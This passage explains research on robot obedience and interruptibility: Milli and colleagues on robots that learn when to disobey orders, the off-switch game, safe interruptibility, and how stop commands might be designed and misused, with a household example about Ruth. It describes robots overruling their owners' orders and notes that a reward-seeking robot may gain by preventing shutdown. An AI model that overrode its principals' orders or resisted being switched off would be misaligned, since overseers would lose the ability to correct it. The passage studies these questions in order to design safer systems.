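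### Learning when to disobey

In the off-switch game, the robot's beliefs are given. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that instead uses a person's orders to learn what they want. After each order, the robot updates its estimate and takes the action that fits the estimate best, even if that means ignoring the order.

If the robot's model of the person is correct, this robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and better if the person sometimes makes mistakes. Milli and colleagues call the difference the autonomy advantage. The robot can gain it only by sometimes disobeying. As it learns more, it eventually follows an order only when that order is the best one. The robot can improve more on the orders of people who make more mistakes, but this takes longer because their orders are noisier.

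This works badly for someone who changes her mind, because the model assumes her goal stays the same. If Ruth had ordered the robot nine times to use the low shelf before changing her mind, she would have to ask for the high cupboard nine times just to bring the odds back to even. Until then, the robot would treat her new orders as slips and keep using the low shelf.

Milli and colleagues tested what happens when the robot's list of features is wrong, using simulated people who usually cared about ten features. When the list included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it should have but still eventually gained the full advantage. When relevant features were missing, it disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. For example, a robot whose list doesn't include whether a cup is chipped would confidently overrule Ruth whenever she moved a chipped one.

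They also found a way to detect this problem. The robot obeys its first ten orders. For each one, it works out what it would have done if that had been the only order it ever received. A robot with the right features would nearly always have done what the person asked. If it would often have done something else, it is probably missing a feature and should keep obeying. In simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and made no difference when they weren't.

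They advise that robots should eventually decide intelligently when to follow orders, but for now should "err on the side of obedience". This is sensible for a robot with one owner, but it leaves open whom to obey when Ruth and Daniel give opposite orders. A robot that obeyed its first ten orders, whoever gave them, could spend its first weekend following the visitor's orders.

### Obeying a stop without learning from it

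A command to stop differs from other orders because stopping usually does little harm. Suppose the time lost to an unnecessary stop counts as 1 point of harm, and ignoring a justified warning counts as 1,000. The robot should then stop if there is more than a 1 in 1,001 chance that the warning is justified. Moving the tablets on the visitor's word required odds of more than 1,000 to 1 in his favour, so the robot can trust him enough to stop but not enough to move them. The robot also has no time to check someone's record when it is about to roll over a child's hand. These are good reasons to obey a stop command from anyone, whatever their trust score or authority.

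But learning from every stop would be a mistake. If the visitor shouted "stop" each time the robot reached for the low shelf, the robot would learn to avoid the shelf, and might also learn to avoid the visitor. Designers want a robot that neither resists being switched off nor seeks it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) explains that if being off earns nothing, a robot that expects a positive reward can do better by preventing people from switching it off, and one that expects a negative reward can do better by getting itself switched off.

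According to *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Orseau and Armstrong defined safe interruptibility as obeying interruptions while still learning the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted the robot again. Some learning methods can do this, as long as the robot gets enough chances to explore. Q-learning, for example, calculates an action's value as if the robot will make the best possible choice afterwards, so a forced stop doesn't lower the value of the action before it. Sarsa, a similar method, uses what the robot actually did next, so repeated stops near a sink would make the route past it look worse than it is.

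The drawback is that some stops are useful corrections. When Ruth stops the robot because it is tilting a full cup, she is telling it something about her preferences. In the off-switch game, this information is the robot's whole reason for keeping the switch. A robot could keep most of the benefit by obeying at once and asking afterwards what was wrong. It would learn only from the answer, and only if the person answering has a say in the task.

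Obeying every stop also has a drawback when stopping is itself harmful, such as when a robot is carrying a pan of hot oil or lifting Ruth out of bed. In the example with the papers, doing nothing was worth 0. If stopping is worth −5 instead, waiting for Ruth's answer is worth 4 − 11e, where e is her error rate. Waiting is then better than acting immediately only if e is below 0.18, instead of 0.4.

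Refusing to act can be dangerous too. In one of Kim and colleagues' scenarios, a young child asks the robot for a blue cup, thinking it contains juice. The robot knows it contains wine. If the robot only refuses, the cup stays within the child's reach, so the robot has to move it away to pass the test.

Designers could define "stop" as "reach a safe position as quickly as possible", so that the robot puts down the pan or finishes lowering Ruth onto the bed. This avoids the worst accidents, but it leaves the robot to judge what is safe, and a stop command is most valuable when the robot's judgement is wrong. A compromise is to list the few tasks in which an immediate halt is dangerous, specify a safe ending for each in advance, and have the robot freeze otherwise.

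People can also misuse the command. The visitor could keep the robot idle all weekend, and an abusive relative could stop it every time it brought Ruth her medicine. The robot could let anyone pause it for a few minutes but only Ruth keep it off for longer. It could also alert someone she has chosen if the pauses continue. An abuser who controls her account could still change both settings.
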